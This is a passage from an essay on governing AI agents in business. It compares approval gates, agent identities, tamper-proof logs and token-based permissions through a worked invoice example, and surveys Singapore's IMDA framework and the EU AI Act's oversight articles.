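They describe these properties as provable, but the system can prove that a physician made the enrolment decision only in the sense that she discharged the burden. Cigna's doctors would have passed that test while spending 1.2 seconds on each claim, so passing it does not show that a physician reviewed the case carefully.

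### Separate identities and protected records

Any of these designs fails if an agent can act as someone else. At the startup, Manji's agents used his account, so a gate that required a manager's approval would have accepted an approval from the agents. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) require every agent to have its own identity and to act only under a delegation from a user. Each delegation has limits. For example, an employee might let an agent read her email only while it is on the company's network. If that agent hands part of the job to another agent, it can pass on no more authority than it has. The system enforces these limits in addition to the company's existing access rules.

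IMDA similarly recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. It adds, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

That limit is too generous for approvals. If a manager may approve invoices, her agent could approve them too under this rule, and the company would lose the check it wanted. If an approval is meant to ensure that a particular person considers the matter, the company has to reserve the power to named people and bar them from transferring it. The gate should then accept approvals only from their accounts, and only after a step that an agent can't complete for them, such as a fingerprint on a separate device. This step would show that the manager was present, though it wouldn't make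 her read the invoice.

The record needs protection too, and Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent IMDA describes, keeps its log where the agent can't alter it. Before each month's payroll, the human resources director signs a document that lists the staff records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the document, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The document resembles the mandates for shopping agents, except that an employer signs it. The system also hides salaries and bank details from the agent, so someone who tricks the agent can't get them from it.

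### The "looks fine" invoice under two designs

Suppose the finance team had used Sterling's design from January. The company sets three conditions for paying an invoice: it matches an order, the warehouse has recorded the delivery, and, if it is over £5,000, a manager has approved it. If either of the first two conditions fails, the code rejects the payment. If only the approval is missing, the code sends the invoice to a manager.

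When the clerk submits September's batch, the code ignores the comment on the £18,000 invoice, finds no delivery and rejects the payment, though nobody has yet read the invoice. The order of the conditions matters because, in Sterling's system, the first one that fails decides what happens next. If the company had put the manager's approval first, the invoice would have gone to a manager, who could have approved it despite the missing delivery.

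The design depends heavily on someone having thought in January to add a condition about deliveries. Without that condition, the system would have paid a £4,000 invoice for missing goods and logged the payment as correct. Sterling's proofs also assume that all activity stops while a person considers an escalated proposal, so that she decides on current information. That may suit a clinic, but in the finance team, where managers are slow to respond, one unanswered request would hold up every supplier. The company would probably hold back only the invoice in question, and would then need a new argument that this was safe.

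With tokens, a manager receives a burden to approve or refuse each invoice. The agent has a permit to comment and an embargo against approving. A clerk receives a permit to pay only after the manager decides. In April, the two impatient clerks see "looks fine" but have no permit, so the payment system blocks their payments. The managers' unfinished burdens accumulate visibly, and somebody has to chase the managers, appoint more of them or change the rule.

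The auditor would benefit most. If she asked about the £18,000 invoice in September, she would find a named manager with an outstanding burden, rather than only a habit, as in the original case. But tokens alone don't ensure that anyone checks whether the goods arrived. A manager who clears forty burdens in a minute would still give the clerk a valid permit for the bad invoice, and the company would lose £18,000 even though its records were in order.

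The company could avoid most of these failures by combining the designs, so that the fixed code requires, among other conditions, that the manager's burden has been met. An invoice for missing goods would then be approved only if someone had also recorded a false delivery, or if a manager had overruled the code under her own name.

### What Singapore and the EU ask for

Singapore's framework is nonbinding guidance. The government launched it in January 2026 for organizations that use agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published the current version in May. The framework recommends that organizations require human approval at significant points, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as payments and permanent deletions. If no approver is available, or nobody has set a rule for a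 new kind of action, the system should refuse by default.

IMDA also wants organizations to audit the people who approve, and suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how fast they respond. Very fast responses are a fair warning sign. Rarely overruling the agent is weaker evidence, as the case of the careful loan officer showed.

One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle requests to its IT department. The agent deals with the easiest 60% of requests itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions. This division looks sensible, especially not letting the agent change permissions. However, Dayos reports how much it saved in licence fees but not how many requests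 the agent got wrong.

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement does not apply yet. Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 will require organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

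These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

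A bank whose clerk confirms every loan refusal therefore has another year before article 14 affects it, though the GDPR's rules on automated decisions already apply. Even then, article 14 will generally require that a person be able to intervene, not that a person approve each result. It won't cover the finance team's invoices, so the company will have to choose its own rule for those.

### Rigid rules

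Critics of fixed rules can point to a plumber who did a job on a Sunday without a purchase order. He deserves to be paid, but the code rejects his invoice because there was no order. A manager with common sense would have paid him the next day.

The company can answer this by setting who decides rather than what they decide. Instead of rejecting an invoice that has no order, it could send it to a manager and let her pay the plumber and record why. This works if such cases are rare. If a third of all invoices go to managers, the company will have late emails and impatient clerks again.

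Models can supply some of the missing judgment without having the power to approve. In Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, a user can approve a type of command once for a whole project, but the assistant has to ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. A finance agent could work the same way. If it had doubts about an invoice that met every condition, it could send the invoice to a manager, but it could never exempt an invoice from a condition. A mistake by the model would then usually waste some of the manager's time rather than lose the company £18,000. IMDA accepts that models can do better than fixed rules where a risk is hard to define, as with harmful content.

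### Empty signatures

A rule that a person must approve everything will produce many approvals but little checking. The evidence from Cigna and from code review supports this objection, and none of the designs above fully answers it. A fingerprint shows that the manager was present, and a token shows that the decision was hers, but neither ensures that she thought about what she was approving.

Asking for fewer approvals would help more than asking for better ones. The finance team's managers had to approve every invoice, including £12 ones for printer paper. If the company openly let the fixed code pay small invoices that had a matching order and delivery, a manager might have five to review each day instead of sixty. She could spend a few minutes on each, and the company could fairly hold her responsible for her decisions. One person would answer for the rule that lets the small invoices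 through, as the head of payroll does for routine code changes.

Companies can also undo this by letting one approval cover too much. When a Tencent user approves a type of command for a whole project, she gives standing authorization for commands she hasn't seen. That is reasonable for routine commands if she knows she is giving it.

### Habits that outrun the rules

People tend to find ways round rules that slow them down, so writing one may be a waste of the company's time. A gate makes this harder, since clerks can't pay by habit if the system won't send the money without a manager's approval. But a busy manager could lend a clerk her password, or have a script approve whatever the agent proposes. Payments would then still go out by habit, and the company wouldn't be able to see it.

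A habit of bypassing a rule can reveal a flaw in the rule, so stricter enforcement isn't always the right response. The clerks who treated "looks fine" as permission to pay were right that most invoices didn't need a manager's approval, but they were wrong to change the rule themselves, for all invoices, without telling anyone. With a quick way to propose changes, they might have got a sensible limit approved in April. The company should also compare its payments with its approvals every month or so, as the auditor eventually did.

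An institution that keeps rules that confer authority also needs a rule about changing them. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker model institutions in which a change takes effect only if the existing rules allow it. Those rules can also make a change depend on its effects. In one example, a government can change the law unless the change would criminalize people's past actions.

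Suppose that in October the company's finance director, embarrassed by the loss, announces that "looks fine" has counted as an approval since April. If she may change the rules only for future invoices, the £18,000 payment remains unapproved. Without that limit, she could read the auditor's findings and then overturn them by changing the rules.

Retroactively cancelling a power can also invalidate decisions that depended on it. King and colleagues imagine a monarch who orders everyone to paint their fences white, and a parliament that later cancels the monarch's power to make laws from a date before the order. The order then becomes invalid too. If a board retroactively cancelled the finance director's power, every approval that depended on her rules would be in doubt, including those for goods the company had long since received and used. The board would do better to cancel her power from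 today and review the doubtful payments one by one.
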